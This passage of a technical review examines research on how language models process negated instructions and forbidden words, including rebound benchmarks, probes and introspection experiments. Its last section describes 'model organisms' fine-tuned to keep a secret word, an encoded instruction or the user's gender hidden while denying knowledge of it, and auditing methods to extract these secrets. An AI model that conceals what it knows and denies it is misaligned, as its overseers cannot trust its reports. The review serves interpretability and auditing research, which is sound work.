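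### The built-in part of the contrast

As Rana acknowledges, some of the difference between successes and failures follows from how the two groups are defined. A prompt counts as a failure only if the forbidden word is the top answer despite the ban, which requires a high $P_1$. Failures therefore always show a smaller drop than successes with the same $P_0$.

A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that $P_0$ is 0.95 for every prompt and that the ban changes $P_1$ to a random value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the model fails by producing the word whenever $P_1$ is above 0.5, the average $P_1$ is 0.75 in failures and 0.25 in successes. The ban then appears to lower the word's probability by 0.20 in failures and 0.70 in successes, a gap of 0.50, even though only chance separates the two groups.

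The actual gap at high $P_0$ was 0.90 − 0.19 = 0.71. The real values of $P_1$ lay closer to the extremes than those in the invented case. The instruction tended to remove either nearly all of a likely word's probability or rather little of it, a pattern that does not follow from the definition.

### Testing explanations against base rates

Stronger attention to the forbidden word than to the negation can't explain why some prompts fail. Attention at the last position, averaged over layers, was stronger to the word's mention than to "Do not" in 89.6% of failures, but also in 92.6% of successes. Prompts with this pattern fail about 24% of the time, slightly less often than prompts in general (25%). The first version of the paper did not report how common its signatures were among successes.

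Rana also compared the word's probability with and without the ban, which divides the prompts into three kinds. (The last figure for successes is what the other two leave.)

| Effect of the ban on the word's probability | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Raised it | 27.2% | 12.8% |
| Lowered it by more than 0.1 | 39.9% | 54.1% |
| Lowered it by 0.1 or less, or left it unchanged | 32.9% | 33.1% |

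A rise is about twice as common in failures as in successes, so unlike the attention pattern, it helps distinguish the two. Part of the difference is again built in, since failures need a high $P_1$. Some of the rises may also be numerical noise. When Rana ran the same prompt in different batches, the next-token probabilities differed by a median of 0.003, and by more than 0.04 in one case in ten.

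In nearly three quarters of the failures, the ban either lowered the word's probability too little to change the answer or had almost no effect on it.

### ReboundBench and its baseline

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of models, nine open ones from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. They tested whether banning a word makes it more likely, as in ironic rebound, the psychological finding that people who try not to think of something, such as a white bear, can end up thinking of it more. Their dataset, ReboundBench, has about 5,000 prompts built from a template that gives a topic, bans a word and continues with a distractor. For example, one prompt asks for a text about farm animals, adds "Do not mention sheep" and continues with a sentence about cows and pigs.

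The distractors contain up to 1,024 tokens. Some are about the topic (semantic), some are grammatical filler (syntactic), and some repeat the surrounding content without the forbidden word. For each model, Mann and colleagues converted the distractor's length into a percentile $\ell$, which they call the load. They measured the forbidden word's probability after the distractor and compared it with a high-load baseline:

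$$\Delta s(\ell) = \log_2 p(X \mid \ell) - \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 p(X \mid \ell \ge 0.95)\right]$$

Mann and colleagues measure how far the forbidden word's surprisal falls, in bits, relative to prompts with the longest 5% of distractors, and count any fall as rebound. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the fall peaked at about 13 bits with semantic distractors and about 6 bits with repetition.

A gain of 13 bits multiplies a word's probability by about 8,000. A word that starts at one chance in ten million would then have one chance in 1,200, and would still almost never appear. Mann and colleagues list their reliance on log-probabilities, without generated text, as a limitation.

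The baseline is a bigger problem because it comes from the same prompts with the same ban. Mann and colleagues assume that by the end of a long distractor the instruction has lost its effect and the word has returned to its natural probability. But the effect of mentioning the word has also weakened by then, and the text just before the measurement is different. A positive $\Delta s$ shows only that "sheep" is more probable shortly after "Do not mention sheep" than long after it. Language models often repeat recent words, so "The farmer likes sheep" might well produce a similar curve.

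Mann and colleagues also ran a neutral condition, but it omits the whole instruction, including the word itself. The table below uses invented numbers to show why neither comparison isolates the effect of the negation. The probability of "sheep" just after the ban is always 1 in 1,000, and the last column gives its difference from each comparison.

| Compared with | Probability of "sheep" | Difference |
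|---|---|---|
| The same ban, 1,024 tokens earlier | 1 in 1,000,000 | +10.0 bits |
| No ban and no mention | 1 in 100,000 | +6.6 bits |
| A recent mention without a ban | 1 in 250 | −2.0 bits |

The first two rows would count as rebound. In the last row, however, the negation cut the word's probability to a quarter of what the mention alone would have produced. ReboundBench does not include this third comparison.

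The results fit an effect of recent mention at least as well as an effect of negation. Mann and colleagues write that rebound "intensifies with longer or semantic distractors", but their table contradicts the claim about length. In 26 of the 27 combinations of model and distractor type, rebound had fallen to half its peak by a load of 0.23. The exception is GPT-OSS-20B with repetition distractors, which had no rebound. A later abstract of *Don't Think of the White Bear* keeps the claim about semantic distractors and omits the one about length.

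The differences between models suggest the same conclusion. Rebound was strongest in BLOOM-560M and GPT-NeoX-20B, which had no training in following instructions, so "do not mention" was just more text for them to continue. Rebound was almost absent in GPT-OSS-20B and intermediate in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both of which have that training.

Mann and colleagues looked for a mechanism by switching off the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time and measuring how the forbidden word's logit changed. Of the more than 1,000 heads, 26.7% raised the logit, 29.7% lowered it and the rest had little effect. The largest effects reached 4 logits, and Mann and colleagues attribute at least 80% of the rebound to about 15 to 20 heads. Of the model's 32 layers, the heads that lowered the logit most were in layers 8 to 13, and those that raised it most were in layers 12 to 17.

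These ablations show that particular heads affect the word's logit, but not that the heads respond to the ban, since a head that copies any recent noun would have the same effect. Repeating the ablations on prompts that mention the word without banning it would help distinguish these explanations. Finding the heads in middle layers doesn't contradict the late-layer finding in Rana's study. Switching off a head includes its effects through later layers, which direct attribution leaves out. The studies also used different models and prompts.

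### Suppressing a concept or building its opposite

How a model handles "not" is easier to study in short sentences than in instructions. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, ICML 2026) used 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that can fly is a" and "An animal that cannot fly is a". A model could handle the second prompt by suppressing words that "fly" suggests, such as "bird", or by constructing a representation of "cannot fly" and promoting words that fit it, such as "dog".

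The six models tested preferred the right answer on 92 to 97% of the positive prompts but on only 45 to 58% of the negated ones. Yet adding the negation shifted their preference in the right direction in 95 to 98% of pairs. Suppose "bird" leads "dog" by 5 logits in the positive sentence and by 1 logit in the negated one. The odds of "bird" over "dog" fall from about 148:1 to less than 3:1, but the model still prefers "bird", which is now the wrong answer.

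Zhou and colleagues trace many of these errors to attention in the later layers, which promotes words associated with the negated concept. In those layers, they let the last position attend only to itself and the first token. When this restriction started at the best layer for each model, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral-7B.

They then traced the negation through the network. By layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B, a linear classifier could tell almost perfectly from the vector at the negated phrase whether "not" had come before it. Attention around layer 14 carried the result to the last position, and disabling it there sharply reduced accuracy. When they applied the logit lens to the attention outputs of layers 10 to 18, the top-ranked words often fitted the whole negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas" and "America" for "not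 in Asia".

In more than 80% of the examples, a language model that labelled these words found at least one related to the negated phrase among the top ten in some layer. In more than 30%, it found words related to the original concept among the most strongly demoted. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models both construct a representation of the negated phrase and suppress the original concept, and that construction is more important.

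The two percentages don't fairly measure relative strength, though, because many words fit "not in Asia", while far fewer are closely tied to Asia. Attention can also suppress a word without making it one of the most demoted. If attention normally adds 5 logits to "bird" but only 1 after "cannot", it has suppressed the word by 4 logits, but "bird" won't appear at the bottom of the list.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found suppression of this kind. They negated questions, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?", and looked at cases where the model had answered the original question correctly. Models repeated the original answer 37 to 71% of the time, with GPT-5.6 Luna at 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 40%. Models failed more often when they had been more confident in their original answer, as with $P_0$ in Rana's study.

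In Gemma 3-12B, negation weakened the attention heads that retrieve "Madrid" from "Spain". Other heads strengthened the general category, here cities, and some feed-forward neurons promoted one member of it, such as "Paris". The promoted word was often the same regardless of the original answer, so Yoon and colleagues doubt that the model identifies the answer to exclude and then picks another. If the promoted word is itself the answer to avoid, the model is especially likely to produce it.

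Suppression also occurred in the failures, but it was weaker. The share of one head's attention that went to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% in successful cases and from 38.1% to 17.2% in failures. Removing those words' contribution to the selected heads' output corrected about 5% of the failures, while doubling the changes in the selected feed-forward neurons corrected about 41%. Strengthening the neurons that promote an alternative therefore seems to correct failures better than further suppression by those heads.

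The two studies disagree less than their summaries suggest, because their tasks differ. A model can represent "not a gas" as solids and liquids, but "not Madrid" leaves every other city, so the model has little to represent beyond the category of cities. A ban on the word "Paris" resembles the second task more closely, although it differs from both in that the prompt contains the word the model must avoid.

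### Does naming a word prime it?

The disagreement over priming is partly about what to compare. Let $P_m$ be the word's probability when the prompt mentions it without banning it. The total effect of a ban then splits into two parts:

$$P_1 - P_0 = (P_m - P_0) + (P_1 - P_m)$$

The first bracket is the effect of mentioning the word, and the second is the effect of forbidding it. Suppose that an unlikely word has a $P_0$ of 0.05, that mentioning it raises this to 0.20, and that the ban lowers it to 0.12. The prompt as a whole has made the word more likely, even though the ban reduced its probability. For a likely word, the values might be 0.80, 0.85 and 0.30. The mention then adds only 0.05, while the ban removes 0.55 because there is more probability to remove.

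| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rana | A ban with no mention | The word's probability rose on about 16% of prompts |
| Candussio and colleagues | A list of forbidden words with no list | Rule-abiding descriptions rose from 34.0% to 91.2% |
| Mann and colleagues | A recent ban with a distant one | The word was more probable soon after the ban |
| Zhou and colleagues | A negated phrase with the same phrase unnegated | Preference moved away from the original answer in 95–98% of pairs |
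| Ramnauth and Scassellati | A ban with a request to include the concept | The concept was usually easier to detect after the request |

Rana's comparison gives the total effect. The ban raised the word's probability on 16% of prompts, and the model still gave an acceptable answer on most of these (about 240, against 170 failures). Rana calls naming the word a risk factor, which is fair for unlikely words, because the ban can barely lower their probability but the mention can still raise it.

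In the Taboo experiment of Candussio and colleagues, which also measures the total effect, naming the words helped a great deal. The figures in the table are for gemma-3-4b-it. GPT-OSS-20B with its reasoning switched off improved from 24.7% to 72.2%. A Taboo card lists the words that players would most like to use, so the experiment tests likely words. It doesn't rule out that the list primed a few of them, because Candussio and colleagues counted whole descriptions and did not measure each word's probability.

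To isolate the effect of forbidding a word, a study has to compare prompts that mention the word in the same way. Zhou and colleagues come closest, since both sentences in each pair contain the same phrase, and they found that negation nearly always pushed in the intended direction. However, their prompts describe things and don't forbid words. Ramnauth and Scassellati's result, which concerns detectability and not output probability, also gives no consistent support to the idea that a ban activates a concept more than a request for it does. None of these studies shows that negation makes a word more likely than the same mention would without it. ReboundBench can't settle the question because both of its comparisons mix the effect of forbidding a word with the effect of mentioning it.

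Adding a neutral mention to Rana's prompts would measure $P_m$ directly and separate the two parts. Rana also suggests replacing the forbidden word with a category, as in "Do not mention any cities", but has not tested this. That prompt wouldn't mention "Paris", but the model would still have to suppress a likely answer. Yoon and colleagues' negated questions didn't name the answer either, and the models still gave it in at least 37% of cases.

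## The presence of a forbidden concept while the model writes something else

The probability of a word at the start of an answer describes a single position. A model that obeys a ban then writes a whole response without the word, and the concept may or may not stay in its activations while it does so. Ramnauth and Scassellati used their probes to look for it in Llama-3.1-8B. Their 17 concept categories include weapons, self-harm, politics and fraud. They took 136 short writing tasks, such as "Describe an arctic environment", and prepared five versions of each:

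| Version | Sentence added to the task |
|---|---|
| Absent | None |
| Request | "Include white bear in the description." |
| Ban | "Do not mention white bear." |
| Indirect ban | The same, with a description of the animal in place of its name |
| Unrelated ban | "Do not mention flowers." |

The probes use activations from the last token, the average over all tokens, or only the tokens of the concept's name. For each method, the next table gives the average probe scores at the layer where the ban and absent versions differed most.

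| Tokens read | Layer | Absent | Request | Ban | Indirect ban | Ban minus absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 3 | 0.389 | 0.366 | 0.667 | 0.604 | 0.278 |
| All tokens | 1 | 0.160 | 0.761 | 0.792 | 0.664 | 0.632 |
| Concept's tokens | 4 | 0.073 | 0.873 | 0.883 | 0.556 | 0.810 |

Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that a forbidden concept remains recoverable even when the model avoids it. The differences between prompts that ban the concept and prompts that leave it out are large and statistically reliable, but they may partly reflect the fact that only the ban names the concept.

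### How much the prompt explains

The largest difference, 0.810, comes from reading the words "white bear" in the prompt, and most of it exists before the model has processed anything. Ramnauth and Scassellati count 33 layers in a 32-layer network, so their layer 0 is presumably the list of token vectors that enters the first layer. At that point "bear" has the same vector in every sentence, so "Do not" can't have affected it. The ban and the request both score 0.802 there and the absent version scores 0.219, a difference of 0.583. In the readings they report from layer 8 upwards, the ban scores between 0.02 and 0.07 lower than the request, so if the ban changes the reading of the word at all, it mostly weakens it.

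The readings behind the difference of 0.632 also include the mention, and the difference peaks after a single layer of processing.

At the last token, the ban scores far above the request (0.667 against 0.366), although both name the bear. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that the ban makes the concept briefly more accessible while the model parses the instruction. The wording of the prompts offers a simpler explanation, assuming that they took this reading at the end of the prompt, as their discussion implies. The ban ends with "white bear", while the request ends with "in the description". If the first few layers mainly collect information from nearby tokens, the final full stop will carry more information about the bear in the ban than in the request. The indirect ban, which ends with "arctic regions", also scores high. In deeper layers, the request's score stays high while the ban's fades,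 so the order reverses. Putting "white bear" at the end of the request would show whether the early peak depends on the ban or on word order.

The indirect ban describes the animal without naming it, but the description includes words that hint at it, such as "white" and "mammal". When Ramnauth and Scassellati repeated this test on Mistral-7B, the difference from the absent version peaked at layer 0, at 0.526. An average of token vectors at layer 0 contains no information about how the words combine, so the probe must have responded to individual words. In Gemma-7B-IT, the difference peaked at 0.481 in the last layer, by which point the model could have combined the words to identify the animal. (For Llama, one of their tables gives a peak of 0.529 at layer 32, while another gives a peak of 0.511 at layer 1.) Readings from late layers are therefore better evidence that the models represented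 the concept, but they still average over the prompt and don't show that the concept was present in the response.

In all three models, scores were highest for the request, lower for the indirect ban and lowest for the absent version. Averaged over layers, the scores in Llama were 0.77, 0.55 and 0.14.

### Attention and the wording of the answers

On average, Llama attended slightly less to the forbidden words under the ban (about 1.0% of attention) than under the request (1.2%), although a model might attend to them more if it kept checking its text against the ban. The comparison between the ban and the unrelated ban found no significant difference (p = .55), but it used only seven pairs of prompts. The result is inconclusive because the confidence interval is compatible with the ban lowering attention to the concept by a sixth or raising it by more than a third.

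Individual heads differed more. One head in layer 14 gave the forbidden words 6.8 percentage points more attention under the ban than under the request. The difference was far too consistent to be chance, but the position of the name also differs between these two prompts. The same head gave the forbidden words 5.3 points more attention under the ban than under the unrelated ban (p = 0.006), but in a model with more than 1,000 heads, about six would reach that p-value by chance.

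Ramnauth and Scassellati then tested whether the concept influenced the answers by measuring how similar in meaning each answer was to the concept. In matched pairs, answers under the ban scored 0.012 higher in similarity than answers in the absent version. They interpret this as the forbidden concept leaking into the text. For example, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

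The results with an unrelated ban, on mentioning flowers, weaken this interpretation. The answers' average similarity to the concepts was 0.275 with no added sentence, 0.284 with a ban on the concept itself and 0.299 with the ban on flowers. Banning flowers therefore moved the answers closer to white bears, knives and the other concepts than banning those concepts did. Prohibitions in general could account for the whole shift, perhaps by changing the length or style of the answer.

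Ramnauth and Scassellati report that the share of answers naming the forbidden concept fell from 10% in the absent version to zero under both kinds of ban. But they excluded answers that broke a ban from their analyses, which may explain the zeros. Their table lists 375 answers for the direct ban and 380 for the indirect ban, compared with 408 for every other version. If the missing answers are the excluded ones, about 8% of answers to the direct ban named the concept, close to the 10% with no instruction. The model also named the concept in only 48% of answers when asked to include it, so it may have followed these instructions poorly.

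The exclusion also affects the similarity scores, because it removes the answers closest to the concept from the two bans but not from the other versions. The leakage could therefore be larger than 0.012, and part of the gap between the ban and the unrelated ban could be artificial. Removing answers that name the concept from all five versions would make the comparison fair.

### Thinking about a word while copying a sentence

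Testing whether a concept is present while a model writes its response requires measuring the model's activations during the response. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey asked Claude models to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Both prompts contain the word and the copied text is the same, so neither the word's presence in the prompt nor the text of the response can explain differences in the activations.

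Lindsey built a concept vector for each word by taking the activations just before the model answers a prompt such as "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then measured the cosine similarity between this vector and the activations at each token of the copied sentence, using unrelated words as a baseline.

In Claude Opus 4.1, about two thirds of the way through the network, the similarity was clearly above the baseline with a prompt to think about aquariums and only slightly above it with a prompt not to. Across words and sentences, the similarity often rose sharply at a few tokens, with no obvious pattern. In all the models, it was higher under "think" than under "don't think", and in most it stayed above the baseline even under "don't think". The gap between the two conditions usually appeared in the second half of the network.

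Lindsey also tested whether a negative phrase near the word is enough to produce the gap. One pair of prompts put "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums" before the sentence to copy. Such pairs produced a much smaller gap or none, whereas promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as the direct instruction. The models were therefore responding to the instruction or incentive in the prompt, not merely to a nearby "don't". The gap alone doesn't show whether "don't think" lowered the reading or "think" raised it.

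In 2026, other researchers repeated the experiment with the same words and sentences on 14 open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. As a baseline, they used a 95% interval for unrelated concept vectors. In every model the reading was above the baseline under "think" and near it under "don't think", though often slightly positive. The gap between the two readings was again much smaller when the prompts merely mentioned the word in a positive or negative sentence.

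Lindsey had found a larger gap in earlier and less capable Claude models, but the open models showed no clear trend with size. In another follow-up, *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, Llama 3.1 8B had the best control, although it was one of the oldest and smallest models tested. Since even a model with 0.3 billion parameters shows the effect, it probably doesn't require anything like deliberate control of thought. One explanation Lindsey offers is that the instruction marks certain tokens as worth attending to, which would change how much of the word later positions retrieve. None of these experiments tests that mechanism directly.

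### Silent and persistent representations

Lindsey also noticed that models differed when told to think about the word. In recent models such as Opus 4.1, the reading returned to the baseline by the final layer, and Lindsey calls such a representation "silent". In the Claude 3 models, the reading was still above the baseline at the final layer, which Lindsey interprets as a "motor impulse" to say the word.

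In some of the open models, the reading for the forbidden concept faded by the final layer, and in others it persisted. The fading was clearest in Qwen3-32B and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, and the Tulu models didn't show it. Qwen3-14B showed both patterns, since the reading for "mirrors" faded while the reading for "denim" persisted.

A reading can persist without the model writing the word. The Qwen and Gemma models had a high probability of copying the sentence correctly under both instructions, even where the reading peaked in the final layers. For example, if the correct next token has a logit of 15, the instruction raises the logit of "denim" from 1 to 5, and we ignore other tokens, the probability of "denim" rises about 55-fold, but only from roughly one in 1.2 million to one in 22,000. A concept vector can also include components that don't affect the word's logit.

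Nor does a silent representation necessarily lack influence. Lindsey argues that a reading at the baseline in the final layer has effectively no effect on the output. This is plausible for the token that the model is about to write. The middle layers, however, have already put their keys and values into the cache, and later positions can read them. (Lindsey's separate experiment with words forced into the model's answer tests an influence of this sort.)

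The concept might fade simply because the last layers shift to representing the next token as the model becomes confident about it. The open-model study tested this with the logit lens, comparing the depth at which confidence rose for each word with the depth at which the concept faded. The two depths were significantly related in only two models. But confidence rose at almost the same depth for every word, and with so little variation, the test doesn't refute the explanation.

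### What the Jacobian lens shows

Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar copying task on several Claude models and applied the Jacobian lens to the copied tokens. In one prompt, they asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first at a range of layers. In the last few layers, it instead ranked "edly" first, the rest of the word the model was writing. The silent representations in Lindsey's experiment similarly faded near the output.

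They then compared five conditions. They counted a trial as positive if the target ranked first at any layer and any copied position. The table shows the results for two of their tasks: thinking of a member of a category and doing mental arithmetic.

| Condition | How often the target appeared |
|---|---|
| No mention | Almost never |
| "X is irrelevant to this task" | Sometimes, but well below a bare mention |
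| "Do not think about X" | About as often as after a bare mention |
| Bare mention | On most trials |
| "Concentrate on X" | Slightly more often than after a bare mention |

Unlike ReboundBench, Gurnee and colleagues also tested a prompt that merely mentions the concept. Forbidding the thought brings the concept into the activations compared with a prompt that omits the word, but has little effect compared with the bare mention. They describe the result as a "white bear" effect, but by their comparison the mention accounts for nearly all of it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, compares the prohibition with a request and with no mention, but not with a bare mention.

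The method of counting may hide some differences, because a concept that ranks first at one layer of one token counts as much as one that ranks first throughout the sentence. If the prohibition made the concept weaker or briefer without removing it, the rate would barely change. The third task, silently counting the characters in a line, followed a different pattern. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the task's difficulty and unclear instructions.

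The drop in the reading when a prompt calls a concept irrelevant is more surprising, because that prompt also names the concept. The mention alone therefore doesn't determine the reading, and the choice of wording can lower it considerably. However, none of these prompts forbids the model from writing a word, and we would need a separate test to learn whether "Paris is irrelevant here" also makes the model less likely to write "Paris".

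In a further experiment, Gurnee and colleagues compared Sonnet 4.5 before and after the training that turns it into an assistant, using 40 concepts, mostly famous names such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Both versions copied the sentence perfectly. In nearly every trial, the concept was among the lens's top five tokens at some position in the copied sentence, whether the prompt said to think about it or not.

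When the prompt forbade the thought, other words appeared beside the concept. Words beginning with "fail" reached the top five in 93% of trials with the trained assistant and 17% with the earlier version, and "damn" did so in 82% and 30%. None of these words appeared when the prompt asked for the thought. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret them as the assistant registering that it had failed to suppress the concept, and the shorter account repeats this interpretation.

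Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the prohibition itself could also bring up ideas of failure, whether or not the concept was present. Comparing trials in which suppression failed with trials in which it succeeded would test this, but this experiment can't do that because the concept appeared in nearly every trial. A useful control would be an instruction the model usually follows, such as not to use the letter Z. If "fail" appeared there too, it would be a response to being forbidden something.

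### Why the readings seem to conflict

Ramnauth and Scassellati's probes detected forbidden concepts with scores above 0.8, but readings from the open models were close to the baseline. Comparing the measurements directly resolves most of this conflict.

| Study | Where it read | Compared with | Result for the forbidden concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramnauth and Scassellati | The concept's name, layer 4 | A prompt without the concept | Much higher (0.883 against 0.073) |
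| Lindsey | Copied sentence, mainly later layers | Unrelated concepts | Often above the baseline |
| Replication in open models | Copied sentence, all layers | Unrelated concepts | Near the baseline, often slightly positive |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Best layer and position in the copied sentence | A bare mention | About equally frequent |

Which tokens a probe reads matters most. A probe applied to the words "white bear" will detect the concept whatever the model is doing when it writes the response. The copying experiments exclude those tokens, so they can detect the concept only if attention carries it into the response or the model reconstructs it there.

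Ramnauth and Scassellati found the largest differences under the direct ban in layers 1 to 4, while the gap between "think" and "don't think" usually appears in the second half of the network. Their last-token readings under the ban also weaken in deeper layers, which agrees with the low readings in the copying experiments.

The baselines account for less of the difference than one might expect. A prompt without the concept and a vector for an unrelated concept both show what a reading looks like when nothing has mentioned the concept. The scales aren't comparable, since probe scores can approach 1, while a cosine similarity of 0.05 might be a clear signal.

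Gurnee and colleagues regularly found the forbidden concept in a copied sentence, but the average similarity in the open models was close to the baseline. Position and depth don't explain this disagreement. The models differ, but so do the methods of combining readings. If a 12-token sentence has a similarity of 0.20 at one token and 0.01 at the other eleven, the average is only 0.026, while a search for the best position finds the 0.20. Lindsey's readings often rose sharply at a few tokens, so the difference in methods could account for much of the disagreement.

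The two instruments also respond to different parts of the activations. Gurnee and colleagues divided concept vectors like Lindsey's into a part made up of a few Jacobian-lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held only 6 to 7% of the variance, which corresponds roughly to squared length. They also found that such directions never account for more than 10% of the variance of the activations. Suppose that a forbidden concept takes up a quarter of that, or 2.5%, in exactly the direction of the lens part of its vector, and that the rest of the activation is unrelated to it. The cosine similarity with the whole concept vector is then

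$$\sqrt{0.065} \times \sqrt{0.025} \approx 0.04$$

The concept could rank first in the lens and still be hard to distinguish from the baseline by cosine similarity. The open-model results are consistent with such a difference between the two measures. When the researchers measured the concept vectors using the lens study's wordings, including "X is irrelevant to this task", they found no more control than with "think" and "don't think".

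The instructions and tasks also differ. "Do not mention white bear" allows a model to represent the animal, which might help it avoid mentioning one, while "Don't think about aquariums" forbids the representation itself. A polar bear is also a plausible thing to mention when describing the Arctic, whereas aquariums are irrelevant to copying a sentence about a painting. The copying experiments can therefore show how an instruction affects a concept's presence, but not whether a preference for a blocked word survives, because the model had no such preference to begin with.

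An experiment on that preference could extend the comparison between a ban on "Paris" and a neutral mention of it from the French and Italian questions to whole paragraphs about the two capitals. The answers would no longer be identical, and those about France would contain clues such as "Seine" and "Louvre". To control for these differences, the researcher could feed each finished paragraph back to the model after a prompt without the ban and take the readings again. Any difference on the same text would come from the prompt.

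## Words a model is trained never to say

A prompt that bans a word has to identify it, so a method that finds the word in the activations may only be detecting the prompt. Researchers can get around this by fine-tuning a model to avoid a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Because they chose the word, they can check whether a given method recovers it. Models with a deliberately planted property are called "model organisms".

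Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, built 20 "Taboo" models around a guessing game. Each is a copy of Google's Gemma 2 9B with its own secret word, a common English noun that is a single token, such as "smile". Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more capable model, wrote the training conversations, which have three to five turns. The assistant gives hints, and the user always either guesses wrongly or asks for another hint, so the secret word never appears in the training text.

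### How a model learns a word it never sees

Predicting the hints teaches the model both the word and the habit of avoiding it. A later set of conversations, about "gold", mentions wedding rings, Olympic victory, alchemists and a metal that doesn't tarnish. A model that represents gold can predict all these hints better than one that has to learn each separately.

The avoidance follows from the usual training loss $L$. For one token of training text, its gradient with respect to the logit of token $v$ is

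$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell(v)} = p(v) - y(v)$$

where $y(v)$ is 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for all others. One of the hints reads "Medals are made from this substance". Suppose the original model gives "gold" a probability of 0.30 after "from". The text continues with "this", so training pushes the logit of "gold" down with a strength of 0.30 and barely affects the logit of "xylophone". The downward push is strongest where the model was most likely to write the word.

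Training a Taboo model encourages it to represent the forbidden word but makes it less likely to write that word. Both the preference for the word and its suppression come from this training, whereas Paech and colleagues suppressed phrases that their models already overused.

### Reading the word at layer 32

Cywiński and colleagues tried to recover each secret word with the logit lens, in five steps:

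1. Let the model answer a prompt.
2. Apply the lens to the output of layer 32 (of 42) at every position in the answer.
3. Average each vocabulary token's lens probability over these positions.
4. Discard every token that the model wrote in the answer.
5. Report the one or five tokens with the highest averages.

With $n$ for the number of positions, the score of token $v$ is

$$s(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \operatorname{lens}(h_{32,t})(v)$$

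Adding up the probabilities without dividing by $n$ would rank the tokens in the same order. The next table shows the calculation for an invented answer, "It can brighten a face".

| Position read | "smile" | "face" | "laugh" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "can" | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| "brighten" | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| "a" | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| "face" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
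| Average | 0.080 | 0.130 | 0.014 |

"Face" has the highest average because the lens at this depth mostly shows what the model is about to write. Step 4 removes it, leaving "smile" first. This step works only if the suppression succeeded, because if the model had written the secret word, the step would have removed that word too.

Most of the score for "smile" comes from the position of "a". In a real answer from the "smile" model, the word's lens probability also peaked at tokens such as "a", "the" and an apostrophe, around layers 30 to 37. The lens shows candidates for the next token, which is usually a noun after "a" or "the" but a verb after "can". In a hint about smiles, the secret word is an obvious candidate for that noun until later layers favour something else. Cywiński and colleagues give a different explanation, citing evidence that such small words carry a lot of information about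 the context. Lens readings after a word like "very", where a noun doesn't fit, would help separate the two explanations.

They also tried a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, trained on layer 32 of the original model. They took the features with the highest average activation over the answer and matched them to words using a prepared list.

The next table gives the results for ten prompts per model. The middle column shows the number of models for which at least one of the ten answers led to the right word.

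| Method | Models with at least one success | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Best other prompting baseline | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, top token | 35% | 16.5% |
| Sparse features, top feature | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens, top five | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse features, top five | 55% | 35% |

The logit lens found the secret word at least once in only 7 of the 20 models, or 35%. If every answer had the same independent 16.5% chance of success, it would have done so in about 84%. The top token was right in nearly half of the answers from the seven successful models and in none from the other 13. Success therefore depended much more on the secret word, or on how its model was trained, than on the prompt. The researchers had also chosen layer 32 because the word often appeared there, which may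 inflate the success rate.

The guessing model can work out the word from the hints alone, so the lens may be detecting the same clues. The original Gemma, which was not trained to hide the word, might also give "smile" a high lens probability after reading "It can brighten a". Applying the lens at a position before the first hint would be a better test.

### Other kinds of secret

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, October 2025) moved the reading to the tokens that open the assistant's turn, using three new Taboo models whose secret words were "gold", "moon" and "cloud". Those tokens come before the answer, so their activations can't depend on its hints. A request like "Clue me in" doesn't identify the word either, so any information about "gold" at that point must come from the trained weights.

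The study added two other kinds of secret. In one, a version of Llama 3.3 70B receives an instruction in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. The model learned to follow the instruction, for instance by answering in the style of a telegram, without revealing it. In the other, a version of Gemma learned to answer as if the user were a woman, or a man, while denying that it knew the user's gender.

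A smaller language model, the auditor, then guessed the secret from one prompt and its answer. The researchers measured how much its guesses improved with each of four readouts. Two of these were the top tokens from the logit lens and the tokens whose embeddings, the vectors that represent them at the input, were most similar to the activation. The other two came from sparse features, either as written descriptions or as the tokens closest to each feature. To select features, they used the score

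$$\text{score}(f) = \bar a_f \,\log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

where $\bar a_f$ is the average activation of feature $f$ at the chosen positions and $d_f$ is the share of ordinary text on which it is active. A feature for punctuation with an average activation of 10 and a density of 0.5 would score 6.9. A feature for gold with an activation of only 3 but a density of 0.001 would score 20.7.

The results below are for ordinary requests, such as asking a Taboo model for a hint. The figures for the word and the gender are percentages of correct guesses. The figures for the encoded instruction are scores from 0 to 100 for how close the best of five guesses came to its meaning.

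| Added to the prompt and answer | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 |
| Logit-lens tokens | 84.0 | 18.5 | 68.2 |
| Tokens with similar embeddings | 85.1 | 48.8 | 55.7 |
| Feature descriptions | 62.4 | 19.9 | 85.4 |
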